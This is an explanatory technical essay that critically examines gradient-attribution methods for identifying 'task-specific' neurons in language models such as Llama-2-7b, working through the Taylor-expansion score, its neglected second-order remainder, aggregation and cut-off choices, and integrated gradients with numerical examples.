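# Finding task-sensitive neurons in language models by gradient attribution, and testing them by deactivation and fine-tuning

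## What a neuron is, and what could tie it to a task

Gradient attribution ranks the units of a neural network by how strongly the network's error on a set of data depends on each one. In large language models, the units are usually neurons, which are small components of the feed-forward layers, and the data usually come from a single task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Several research groups have proposed that the top-ranked neurons are "task-specific". They test this by switching those neurons off and measuring how much worse the model performs, or by training only those neurons and measuring how much it improves.

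Two papers from 2024 applied this idea to large language models. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, tested the neurons by both deactivation and fine-tuning. Song, He and colleagues (2024), in *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, turned the neurons' activity both down and up. Both groups used versions of Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta with roughly seven billion weights. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, later applied a related method to six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion weights.

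The question grew out of earlier searches for neurons that hold single facts ("knowledge neurons"), neurons that serve one human language, and "skill neurons" in smaller transformers. Leng and Xiong reasoned that if there are language neurons, there may also be task neurons, since learning many languages is a kind of learning many tasks. Song and colleagues thought tasks were the harder case because nobody can list all the examples of a task, and because the abilities that different tasks require may depend on one another, without clear borders.

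### The feed-forward layer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7b, called the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice. First, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward layer performs a calculation on the updated vector alone and adds the result. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

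In its plain form, and without the constant terms that many models omit, the feed-forward calculation is

FFN(x) = f(xW₁)W₂

Here x is the vector, and W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights. Multiplying x by W₁ gives a longer list of numbers, usually four times as long as x. The activation function f then acts on each number separately; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying by W₂ brings the list back to the original length.

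Each entry of the long middle list is the activation of one neuron. A neuron therefore has two sets of weights. Its column of W₁ determines how active it is on a given input, and its row of W₂ is a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, multiplied by the activation. The whole output is the sum of these vectors over all neurons in the layer. (Leng and Xiong define a neuron as a column of W₁ or W₂. In their notation the output weights of a neuron form a row of W₂, but their score applies to hidden units, so this looks like a slip of notation.)

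The text that activates a neuron can have a recognisable pattern. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and had graduate students annotate the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most. One neuron responded to military phrases ending in "base" or "bases", another to text about television shows. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer. So even in this small model, the evidence does not favour the view that each neuron has a single function.

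### Gating, and the count for Llama-2-7b

Llama models use a different form, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed because it gave lower error in his tests. (He offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence".) It has three matrices:

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up)W_down

The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. One neuron now has a column of the gate matrix, a column of the up matrix and a row of the down matrix. Its activation is the gate value after Swish multiplied by the up value.

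If the gate column gives 2 and the up column gives −3, Swish turns the 2 into about 1.76, the activation is about −5.3, and the layer subtracts about 5.3 times the neuron's output vector. If the up column had given 3 instead, the layer would have added the same amount. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same gated neuron can add its vector in one context and subtract it in another. This complicates the idea of switching a neuron off. Under ReLU, zero is the lowest possible activation and many neurons have it on any given input, whereas a gated neuron's activation can be above or below zero.

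A third matrix adds weights, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third to compensate. Llama-2-7b follows roughly the same proportion, with 11,008 neurons per layer instead of 16,384, which is four times its vector length. Its 32 layers contain 352,256 neurons. Song and colleagues select 5 per cent of them, or 17,613 neurons; the 10 per cent that Leng and Xiong select would be about 35,000.

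Leng and Xiong describe their method with the plain formula, but Llama-2-7b is gated, so it is unclear whether a neuron's "output" means the value after the gate or the full product. Song and colleagues explicitly use the gate, up and down matrices and take gradients with respect to the gate weights.

### Loss, gradient and fine-tuning

The loss measures how badly the model predicted. After a prompt, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. For a task, researchers combine the loss over many examples and can choose what to include. Song and colleagues count only the special tokens that separate parts of the prompt, because adding noise at those tokens disturbed the model's answers most. Han and colleagues use the difference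 between the model's scores for two competing answers instead of the loss.

The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation is the rate at which the loss changes as the activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 and the gradient is −0.03, raising the activation by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.003. The gradient score is the absolute value of the activation times the gradient, which is 0.06 here. It is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the activation went from 2.0 to zero. The score is efficient to compute because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all neurons at once, whereas removing neurons one by one takes a separate run for each, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes.

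Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the weights. It computes how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that has already had its general training, using a narrower set of examples. It can usually change all the weights, but selective fine-tuning changes only those of the selected neurons.

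### What counts as a task

A "task" in these studies is something quite concrete: a dataset, a prompt format and a metric.

Leng and Xiong use twelve datasets, two for each of six kinds of task: sentiment classification, paraphrase detection, inference between sentences, summarisation, question generation and turning data into text. They measure accuracy on the first three kinds and Rouge-L, which compares the wording of an output with that of a reference text, on the other three. Song and colleagues take eight tasks from a public collection and give the model an instruction and five worked examples. They use half of each dataset to find the neurons and the other half to test them, and they count an answer as correct only if it matches the label exactly. Han and colleagues define a task as a set of minimal pairs, each made up of two nearly identical prompts with different correct answers,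 such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Many of their tasks also have a fixed prompt template.

A task's format and metric can matter as much as the skill the task is named after. In one example from Song and colleagues, the correct answer is "seven", but the unmodified model answers "7", which exact match marks as wrong. With the selected neurons turned up, the model answers "seven". This improves the measured result, but it is no evidence that the neurons helped the model understand the question.

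*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a related finding about circuits, the sets of components that an attribution method picks out for a task. With one of its methods, the circuits for three multiple-choice tasks, one on copying colours and two on science questions, overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Four claims about a neuron

The literature makes at least four different claims when it ties a neuron to a task.

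- The neuron is *sensitive*: its gradient score on the task's data is high, say in the top 5 or 10 per cent.
- It is *needed*: the model does worse on the task after deactivation, which means fixing the neuron's activation at some baseline value, most often zero.
- It is *specific*: deactivation hurts this task much more than it hurts others.
- It is *trainable*: training its weights, with all others frozen, improves the task.

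In practice, researchers test the last three on whole sets of neurons. For need and trainability, they usually compare the result with a random control, which is the same experiment on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

No claim on the list entails the next, but papers move between them easily. Leng and Xiong set out to detect "task-sensitive" neurons, show that deactivating and training them has larger effects than the random control, and on that basis rename them "task-specific". Their main experiments bear on need and trainability, and the comparison across tasks is in an appendix. Song and colleagues build specificity into their definition, which requires a large effect on one task and a minimal effect on others. *SelectInfer* (2026), a paper on running models on small devices, uses "task-specific" for neurons that are consistently among the 40 per cent most active on a dataset.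 That measure does not use the loss, so it does not even establish sensitivity. Han and colleagues are more careful. They say that attribution identifies the neurons that *should* matter, and they run deactivation experiments because the scores alone do not show whether those neurons do matter.

Specificity also depends on which tasks are compared. A neuron used for both subject-verb agreement and word endings would support the possibility, raised by Han and colleagues, that language tasks share neurons that reasoning tasks do not use, and would count against the claim that each dataset has its own neurons.

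The comparison can also be made in two ways, and each can mislead. The first is to deactivate task A's neurons and compare the damage to A with the damage to B, but if A is a fragile task, almost any deactivation will look specific to it. The second is to measure only task A and compare the damage from deactivating A's neurons with the damage from deactivating B's. A's neurons can pass this second test even if deactivating them damages every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the second comparison for its circuits. Leng and Xiong report both, as do Han and colleagues.

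### A neuron for English

A neuron could be strongly active on every English sentence and have an output vector that raises the probability of English words. On a dataset of English tweets labelled "positive" and "negative", it would get a high score and so count as sensitive, because its activation is large and the loss depends on it, the labels being English words. If it were deactivated, the model would drift towards words of other languages where it should answer "positive". Accuracy might fall from, say, 90 to 60 per cent, so the neuron would also count as needed. Deactivating most randomly chosen neurons would do far less damage, so the comparison with a random control would give the result expected of a sentiment neuron.

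But the neuron also appears at the top of the lists for English news summaries and questions about English contracts, and deactivating it hurts those tasks too. It isn't specific to sentiment, and experiments on the tweets alone could not show this.

Song and colleagues considered this possibility when they wrote that neurons for sentiment analysis need not include "general English neurons", and it is one of their reasons for looking only at special tokens. Neurons similar to the invented one have also been found in practice. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) lists the top 0.5 per cent of neurons for each of seven tasks and finds that a relatively large number are influential for all seven. It first removes these shared neurons from every list to isolate the task-specific ones.

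### From score to specificity

Getting from a high score on a task's data to a neuron specific to that task takes at least seven premises:

1. The neuron is the right unit. What the model does for a task, it does in individual neurons and not only in patterns spread across many of them.
2. A high gradient score means that removing the neuron would change the loss considerably.
3. The change would be for the worse. Because the score drops the sign, a neuron that holds the model back on the task ranks as high as one that helps.
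4. What holds for neurons singly holds for the set, so that removing thousands together does roughly what their separate scores suggest.
5. When deactivation lowers the metric by more than the random control does, the cause is the absence of what the neurons contributed, and not a disturbance that the baseline value itself brings into the network.
6. Deactivation lowers the metrics of other tasks much less.
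7. The difference between tasks comes from the work each task requires, and not from its prompt format, its vocabulary or its fragility.

The English neuron can satisfy the first five and still fail the sixth. None of the premises is about trainability. An improvement after selective fine-tuning shows that the chosen weights can learn the task. It supports specificity only if the weights that learn a task well are also the ones the model used for it before training.

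## The gradient score: estimating what removing a neuron would do

Leng and Xiong define a neuron's relevance to a task as the size of the change in the loss when the neuron's activation goes from its actual value to zero. They estimate this change from the gradient rather than measuring it, and the estimate is fast enough to compute for every neuron in the model. The derivation drops a term that can be several times larger than what remains.

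### The derivation

Let a be a neuron's activation at one token, and let L(a) be the loss as a function of that activation, with the input and all the weights fixed. Setting the neuron to zero changes the loss by

ΔL = L(0) − L(a)

A Taylor expansion describes a function near a point by means of its value and its derivatives at that point. Expanding L around the actual activation a, and asking for its value at zero, gives

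L(0) = L(a) − a·L′(a) + ½a²·L″(ξ)

L′ is the gradient. L″ is the second derivative, or curvature, which is the rate at which the gradient itself changes. ξ is some number between 0 and a. The last term is the remainder, and with it the equation is exact. Without it, ΔL ≈ −a·L′(a), and the absolute value of this is the gradient score:

score = |a · ∂L/∂a|

On a graph of the loss against the activation, the score estimates the effect of removing the neuron by following the tangent at a back to zero. The estimate is exact if the loss is a straight line between a and zero, and otherwise it is off by the remainder.

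The proof in Leng and Xiong's appendix expands around zero instead of around a. Taken literally, this would require the gradient in a model that already lacks the neuron, which is a different number and would need a separate run for each neuron. Their final formula uses the gradient in the intact model, so the expansion must be around a, as above.

They also assume that the neurons are independent of one another. A single neuron's score doesn't depend on this assumption, because the gradient already includes the response of every later layer to a small change in that neuron. The assumption matters only when someone adds up the scores of many neurons to predict what removing all of them would do.

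### Why the estimate is cheap

Computing the scores for a batch of examples takes one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass, whereas direct removal takes a forward pass for every neuron. If a forward pass took one second, removing each of Llama-2-7b's 352,256 neurons in turn would take about four days per batch, while computing the gradient scores would take a few seconds. Zhang and colleagues recommend using gradients to narrow down the candidates, then testing the shortlist with real interventions.

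Computing gradients takes extra memory because the backward pass needs the activations. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) identifies gradient computation and memory as the main burden of gradient-based methods, though this burden is small compared with that of removing neurons one at a time.

### From saliency maps to pruning to translation

Leng and Xiong credit gradient attribution to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, whose 2014 paper on image classifiers introduced saliency maps. A saliency map shows the gradient of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to each pixel, so it is brightest where a small change would alter the score most. Saliency maps use only the gradient, whereas Leng and Xiong multiply it by the neuron's activation. That multiplication and the Taylor expansion that justifies it come from research on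 pruning, which means deleting parts of a network to make it smaller and faster.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, looked for feature maps that an image network could do without. (A feature map is the output of one filter at all positions of the image, and corresponds to a neuron here.) They derived the product of activation and gradient as an estimate of how much the loss would change if a map were removed. They then repeatedly deleted the map with the lowest score, trained the network a little more and computed new scores.

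An older method, Optimal Brain Damage, uses the second-order term of the expansion instead, on the grounds that the gradient in a fully trained network is close to zero on average. Molchanov and colleagues argued that although the first-order product may average to zero over many examples, its absolute value does not. In their implementation, computing Optimal Brain Damage scores took 30 times as long as computing first-order scores. According to the survey *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), first-order scores are generally much faster to compute, but pruning with them loses slightly more accuracy.

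Xie, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, applied the score to a small translation model with six encoder and six decoder layers. They averaged each neuron's score over all language pairs and called the top 90 per cent in each layer "general". They assigned each remaining neuron to the language pairs for which its score was more than 0.7 times its highest score for any pair.

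Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *LANDeRMT*, did something similar with the large language model BLOOM-7b1. They first picked the four layers at which the average activations changed most from one layer to the next. Within those layers, they labelled as "language-general" the 90 per cent of neurons whose scores varied least between languages, and assigned each of the others to the language on which it scored highest. Leng and Xiong say that their proof follows these two papers, and Xiong is also an author of *LANDeRMT*.

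The formula stayed almost the same across these uses, but the interpretation of a high score changed. In pruning, a high score only meant that a unit should not be removed yet. Xie and colleagues called a neuron *general* if its average score was high. Leng and Xiong take the neurons with the highest scores on one task's data and call them task-specific. Both translation papers compared a neuron's scores across languages before calling it specific to any of them. Leng and Xiong's selection rule does not compare scores across tasks, so a neuron that scores high on all twelve of their datasets is labelled specific to every one.

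It is also unclear how much the gradient adds. Xie and colleagues tried a second score, the average absolute activation, which ignores the loss. They measured translation quality in BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. Across eight translation directions, training with the gradient score gave an average of 30.12, compared with 29.89 for the activation score and 28.87 for the ordinary multilingual model. From English into twelve languages, the activation score gave a slightly better result, 36.66 against 36.58. These tests used the scores for training, so they do not show that the two scores would predict the effect of removal equally well. But good results after selective training are weak evidence for the Taylor argument if a score that does not rely on it works about as well.

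### The dropped remainder

Successive papers made stronger claims to justify leaving out the remainder. Molchanov and colleagues neglected it mostly because it took a lot of computation, and partly because they wrote that ReLU "encourages a smaller second order term". Xie and colleagues wrote that with ReLU the first derivative of the loss tends to be constant, so the second-order term tends to zero by the end of training. Leng and Xiong wrote that the remainder "can be ignored" because the second and higher derivatives of the activation function tend to zero.

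That argument concerns the wrong function. The remainder contains the curvature of the *loss*, and the loss can curve even if every activation function in the model is perfectly straight. Suppose that the neuron affects the loss through a single quantity z, such as the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer. Then L(a) = ℓ(z(a)), where ℓ turns the margin into a loss, and by the chain rule

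L″(a) = ℓ″(z)·z′(a)² + ℓ′(z)·z″(a)

Straight activation functions can help only with the second term. The first term contains the curvature of ℓ, and ℓ is curved because it is the negative logarithm of a probability.

For a neuron in the last layer, one can write the curvature down almost exactly. Before the model computes probabilities, it gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Suppose that each unit of activation adds u_t to the logit of token t (this ignores a normalisation step after the last layer). Then

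L″(a) = Σ p_t (u_t − ū)²

where p_t is the probability the model gives to token t and ū is the average of u_t under those probabilities. The curvature is the variance of the neuron's effect across the tokens that the model considers possible. It is zero if the neuron raises all of these tokens equally, in which case it has no influence on the prediction, or if the model is completely certain. So any last-layer neuron that affects the prediction at all has a remainder, whatever the activation function.

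The premise about activation functions also fails for the main model in the study. Llama-2-7b uses Swish (also called SiLU), a smooth function whose second derivative peaks at ½ at zero and becomes small only for inputs well away from zero. The gated layer then multiplies the Swish output by the up value. Both factors depend on the residual stream, and the product of two changing quantities is curved even where each is linear. Attention and normalisation add further curvature between the neuron and the loss. The neuron's own activation function does not add to this curvature, because it is applied before the activation a is produced.

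The slope would be somewhat steadier in a network of plain ReLUs, where it changes only at points where a later neuron switches on or off. But moving an activation to zero can cross many such points.

### Two neurons and a confident model

A small example shows how large the error can be. A model chooses between two answers, and s is the difference between the logit of the correct answer and that of the wrong one. The loss is

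L = ln(1 + e^(−s))

Two neurons contribute 4 and 1 to the sum s, so s = 5. There is no activation function between the neurons and the loss, so the condition Leng and Xiong rely on holds exactly.

The model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.993, and the loss is 0.0067. The gradient of the loss with respect to s is −1/(1 + e⁵), or about −0.0067. Each score is the neuron's contribution times the size of this gradient, which gives 0.027 for the first neuron and 0.0067 for the second.

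Removing the first neuron leaves s = 1 and raises the loss by 0.307, to 0.313. This increase is eleven times the neuron's score. Removing the second leaves s = 4 and raises the loss by 0.011, which is 1.7 times its score. The scores rank the two neurons correctly, but the first neuron's score is only four times the second's, while removing it raises the loss about 27 times as much. Adding the second-order term at the actual activation brings the estimate for the first neuron to only 0.080, about a quarter of the true increase.

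The reason is that the loss is nearly flat at s = 5 and becomes steep only further down. The gradient describes the flat part, while removal goes down the slope. The more confident the model is, the flatter the loss at the starting point, as one can see by keeping the first neuron's contribution at 4 and varying the rest of the model:

| Contribution of everything else to s | Probability of the correct answer | Score of the neuron | True increase in loss on removal |
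|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.027 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.0013 | 0.018 |

The true effect also shrinks as the model becomes more confident, because the rest of the model can increasingly make the prediction without the neuron. But the score shrinks much faster, falling by a factor of 75 between the first row and the third, while the true effect falls by a factor of 11.

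This affects a ranking over a whole dataset, because one example on which the model is uncertain counts as much as 75 on which it is confident. A neuron that contributes only 0.1 where the model is uncertain has a score of 0.05, nearly twice that of the neuron that contributes 4 at s = 5, although removing the latter would do about six times as much damage. The highest-ranked neurons for a task may therefore be those that decide the difficult examples, while neurons that contribute most on easy examples rank lower. If the model has mastered the task, those lower-ranked neurons would be the more interesting ones.

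The score can also be too high. If the margin of 5 were made up of 9 from other neurons and −4 from one neuron that favours the wrong answer, that neuron would again score 0.027, but removing it could lower the loss by at most 0.0067, the entire loss. A neuron that contributes 1 to the margin would score a quarter as much, yet removing it would change the loss by more.

The absolute value of the score does not distinguish neurons that help with a task from neurons that hurt it. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) keeps the two apart. Ignoring the sign was useful in pruning. Molchanov and colleagues actually removed feature maps and found that deleting those with the smallest absolute effect on the loss preserved accuracy better than deleting those whose removal lowered the loss, apparently because large changes in either direction made the network unstable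 as they accumulated. This reason does not apply when looking for neurons that *help* with a task.

Integrated gradients, which take the gradient at several points between zero and the actual activation, are an attempt to deal with the flatness.

### Against real removal, within and across layers

The example is invented, and the errors may partly average out over many neurons and inputs. Molchanov and colleagues checked the score's accuracy on image networks. They trained VGG-16, a network with 4,224 feature maps, to recognise 200 species of birds, then removed each map in turn and recorded the absolute change in loss. They compared the ranking of maps by this change with the ranking by score, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

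Within a layer, the correlation averaged 0.73, ranging from 0.95 in the first layer to 0.54 in the eighth. The score is therefore useful for screening neurons, but it is far from a measurement of what removing them would do. Across the whole network, the correlation of the raw scores was only 0.14. It rose to 0.73 when the researchers divided each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer.

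They found the same pattern in all five of their combinations of network and dataset: between 0.02 and 0.37 for raw scores across layers, and between 0.55 and 0.78 after rescaling. (On ImageNet, the largest dataset, Optimal Brain Damage did better without rescaling than the gradient score did with it, at 0.72 against 0.55.)

If the first-order estimate were accurate, raw scores from different layers should be comparable without rescaling, because they all estimate a change in the loss. The mismatch is more likely to come from an error that depends on the layer than from Molchanov and colleagues' choice to average over the positions of a feature map instead of summing. Averaging lowers the scores of the early layers, where the maps are largest, but the raw scores put those layers too high.

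Ranking neurons across the whole model can select a very different set from ranking them within each layer. In Llama-2-7b, taking the top 10 per cent of each layer selects about 1,100 neurons in each of the 32 layers. Taking the top 10 per cent of the whole model selects the same total, 35,226, but these could in principle include every neuron in three layers and none in most of the others. A random control drawn evenly from all layers would then differ from the selected neurons in depth as well as in score.

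Xie and colleagues rank neurons within each layer, and Zhu and colleagues do the same within each of their four chosen layers. Leng and Xiong do not say whether they rank within layers.

Ranking by layer isn't a safe default either, because it takes the same share of neurons from every layer even if some layers matter more to the task. The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the assumption of equally important layers doesn't hold in networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Transformers have these connections throughout, and they form the residual stream.

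Later work on pruning gave more support to the estimate itself. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), also on image networks, used the squared change in loss and found "significant agreement with true importance" even for the first-order version. Leng and Xiong do not compare their scores with the effects of removing single neurons from Llama-2-7b. Such a comparison would be feasible on a sample. Testing a thousand neurons, drawn from all layers and all levels of the ranking, would take a thousand forward passes per batch.

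### Summing over tokens and examples

The derivation covered one activation at one token. But a neuron has an activation at every token of every example, so we need a way to combine thousands of products into one score.

Removing a neuron sets it to zero at all tokens at once. To first order, the effect on the average loss over N examples is therefore the sum of all the products, signs included, and the absolute value comes last:

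|(1/N) Σ_examples Σ_tokens a·∂L/∂a|

The alternative is to take the absolute value earlier, for each example or even for each token, and to average afterwards:

(1/N) Σ_examples |Σ_tokens a·∂L/∂a|

Suppose a neuron is equally active on two film reviews and always pushes the model towards the answer "positive". Removing it would raise the loss by 0.30 on the favourable review and lower it by 0.30 on the unfavourable one. Its score is zero if we average these changes before taking the absolute value, but 0.30 if we take the absolute value for each example first. A second neuron helps a little on both reviews, and removing it would raise the loss by 0.05 each time, so its score is 0.05 by either method. The second neuron therefore ranks higher only if we average first.

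Here the signed sum looks like the better choice, because the first neuron has only a bias towards one label and cannot tell the reviews apart. But the signed sum has a serious defect of its own. A neuron adds its activation times its output vector v to the residual stream, and from this it follows that

Σ a·∂L/∂a = v · ∂L/∂v

when both sides cover all tokens and examples. The right-hand side contains the gradient with respect to the neuron's output weights, and training pushes this gradient towards zero. In a model fully fine-tuned on a task's data, the signed sum is therefore close to zero for *every* neuron, including those whose removal would ruin the model. The whole effect of removal on the average loss then lies in the remainder.

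Optimal Brain Damage relies on the same argument in another form, and it is the strongest reason to distrust a derivation that drops the remainder. The argument applies less to a model that has never trained on the task, because its gradient is still some way from zero. Leng and Xiong ran their deactivation experiments on a model already fine-tuned on a mixture of tasks. If they took the scores from that model, a signed sum would have given them little information.

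Molchanov and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over positions and then taking the absolute value for each image. They note that if the products are normally distributed around zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. In that case, the score measures how much the neuron's effect varies between examples. This may well be a good sign of importance, as their correlations suggest, but it isn't the quantity the Taylor expansion was meant to estimate.

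Papers differ in whether they take the absolute value before or after averaging over the data. Xie and colleagues take it before averaging over training examples. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025), which scores weights, gives a formula that takes it after. Zhang and colleagues list both options without preferring either. Leng and Xiong give the formula for a single activation and do not say how they combine tokens or examples, so another group could follow their description and get a different list of neurons.

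The score also depends on which tokens are included. Song and colleagues restrict the calculation to special tokens in the prompt. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) summarises the underlying view that a few pivotal tokens hold most of the task-relevant information. Summing over all tokens instead gives more weight to neurons that are active throughout a text, particularly if absolute values are taken before summing, so that positive and negative terms cannot cancel.

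### The cut-off

The last step is to select the top-ranked neurons, and researchers differ on how many to take. Leng and Xiong take the top 10 per cent, Song and colleagues 5 per cent, and *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* 0.5 per cent. The cutoff varies just as much among researchers who select by activation instead of gradient. *SelectInfer* uses 40 per cent, while *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes a study of "safety neurons" that intervened on roughly 5 per cent and restored 90 per cent of the safety behaviour.

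Leng and Xiong list as a limitation that they did not analyse such settings in detail and "only used empirical values". In the translation papers, by contrast, Xie and colleagues tested shares of general neurons between 80 and 95 per cent, and Zhu and colleagues found that translation quality peaked at 90 per cent general neurons and at four layers. These tests show which setting trains the best translation model, but they don't establish a natural boundary between two kinds of neuron at that point, and there is no reason to expect a boundary at 10 per cent for every task.

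Selecting a fixed percentage of neurons also gives a set of the same size for every task. The top 10 per cent of Llama-2-7b contains 35,226 neurons for sentiment classification, and it would contain 35,226 for a dataset of random characters. The size of the set therefore does not show whether a task depends on few neurons or many. A fixed threshold on the score would let the size vary, but it would select very few neurons for a task on which the model is nearly always confident, because the scores would be low throughout.

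The cut-off also affects how much two lists overlap by chance. If two unrelated sets each contain a fraction q of all neurons, their expected Jaccard overlap is about q/(2 − q). This is 0.25 per cent at a cut-off of 0.5 per cent, 5.3 per cent at 10 per cent, and 25 per cent at 40 per cent. *SelectInfer* reports an overlap of 24 to 26 per cent between different tasks, compared with 58.6 to 69.5 per cent between samples of the same task, and interprets the lower figure as partial reuse of neurons across tasks. If its measure is the Jaccard index, chance alone would produce the lower figure at a 40 per cent cut-off.

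Some methods adjust the scores before selecting neurons. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* describes one such method, query-relevant neuron cluster attribution, which lowers the score of any neuron that ranks high for many different queries and removes neurons tied to generic tokens, such as the letters of multiple-choice options. This restores the comparison that the translation papers made, which is missing when a method simply takes the top 10 per cent of neurons. It also makes the result depend on which other queries are in the collection.

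## Integrated gradients, attribution patching and signed scores

The gradient score uses the slope of the loss at a single point, compares every activation with zero and discards the sign. Researchers have changed each of these choices. Integrated gradients average the slope over a path, attribution patching compares a neuron's activation with its value on another input, and signed scores separate neurons that help with a task from neurons that hinder it. Some methods combine two of these changes.

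### Integrated gradients

For a neuron with activation a and a baseline value of zero, the integrated gradient is

IG = a · ∫₀¹ L′(αa) dα

Here α is the fraction of the neuron's actual activation a at which we take the gradient. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the result equals L(a) − L(0), so its absolute value is the size of the change in the loss when the neuron is set to zero. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a sum. They run the model with the neuron set to 1/m, 2/m and so on up to m/m of its actual activation, take the gradient each time, average the m gradients and multiply by a.

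In the earlier example, two neurons, A and B, contribute 4 and 1 to the margin s, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)). Removing A raises the loss by 0.307, but A's gradient score is only 0.027. As A's contribution goes from 0 to 4 and B's stays at 1, s goes from 1 to 5, and the size of the loss's slope falls from 0.269 to 0.0067. The average size of the slope over that range is 0.077, and multiplying it by A's contribution of 4 gives the full 0.307.

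A sum with few steps falls short of this. With four steps, the slopes are 0.119, 0.047, 0.018 and 0.007, which gives 0.19. Twenty steps give 0.28. Both sums are too low because they use the slope at the end of each interval, where the curve is flattest. Using the slope at the middle of each interval gives 0.299 with only four steps, so the position of the steps matters more here than their number.

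Integration also corrects scores that are too high. For the earlier neuron that contributes −4 to a margin of 5, the integrated gradient has the right size (0.0066) and direction.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* to look for neurons that hold single facts in BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words. They approximated the integral in 20 steps, evaluating the gradient at the end of each interval. They integrated the gradient of P, the probability of the correct answer, instead of the gradient of the loss L. Since ∂P/∂a = −P · ∂L/∂a, this gives less weight to prompts where the model gives the correct answer a low probability.

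For each fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, they used several differently worded prompts. On each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. To remove neurons that respond to syntax or vocabulary, they then kept only those that most of the prompts had in common, starting with a threshold of 70 per cent and adjusting it. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent.

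Dai and colleagues also ranked neurons by activation alone and applied the same filter. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5 per cent. Facts of different kinds shared about half of these neurons (1.92 of 3.96), compared with 0.09 of 4.13 for integrated gradients. Using the gradient clearly helped here, whereas in the translation experiments of Xie and colleagues the activation score did about as well. The filter would also be useful for tasks, where it could keep only neurons that score high under several prompt formats of the same task.

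### One neuron or a whole layer

Integrating over one neuron uses m forward and backward passes to approximate the effect of removing that neuron, but a researcher can measure this effect directly with one forward pass.

Integrated gradients saves time only if many neurons change together. If every neuron in a layer is set to the fraction α of its activation, a single backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. The formula in Dai and colleagues changes one neuron, but their reported runtime of 13.3 seconds per fact, with nine prompts, suggests that they changed whole layers at once. BERT has 36,864 neurons, so changing them one at a time would take 6.6 million passes per fact, compared with 2,160 for changing them layer by layer.

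Scaling neurons together changes what the score measures. If A and B both rise from zero at the same rate, s goes from 0 to 5, and the scores are 0.549 for A and 0.137 for B. These add up to 0.686, the effect of removing both neurons, and divide that effect in proportion to the neurons' contributions. Removing A alone raises the loss by 0.307, and removing B alone raises it by 0.011, about a twelfth of B's joint score.

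Whether that is a defect depends on what the researcher plans to do with the neurons. Suppose that forty neurons contribute 0.1 each in place of A:

| | One of the forty neurons | Sum over all forty |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 0.00067 | 0.027 |
| True effect of removing it alone | 0.00070 | 0.028 |
| Integrated gradient, all forty scaled together | 0.0077 | 0.307 |
| True effect of removing all forty | – | 0.307 |

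The gradient score is almost right for a single small neuron but eleven times too low for the set, and exact measurements of single neurons would do hardly any better. The fourth premise from the first section, that what holds for single neurons holds for the set, fails here even though each neuron's score is accurate. Since the task experiments remove thousands of neurons at once, joint scores may predict their results better.

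But scaling one layer at a time covers only sets of neurons within a single layer, and the selected neurons usually lie in many layers. It also makes scores hard to compare across layers, because if the model cannot do without a layer, every neuron in that layer receives a share of a very large effect.

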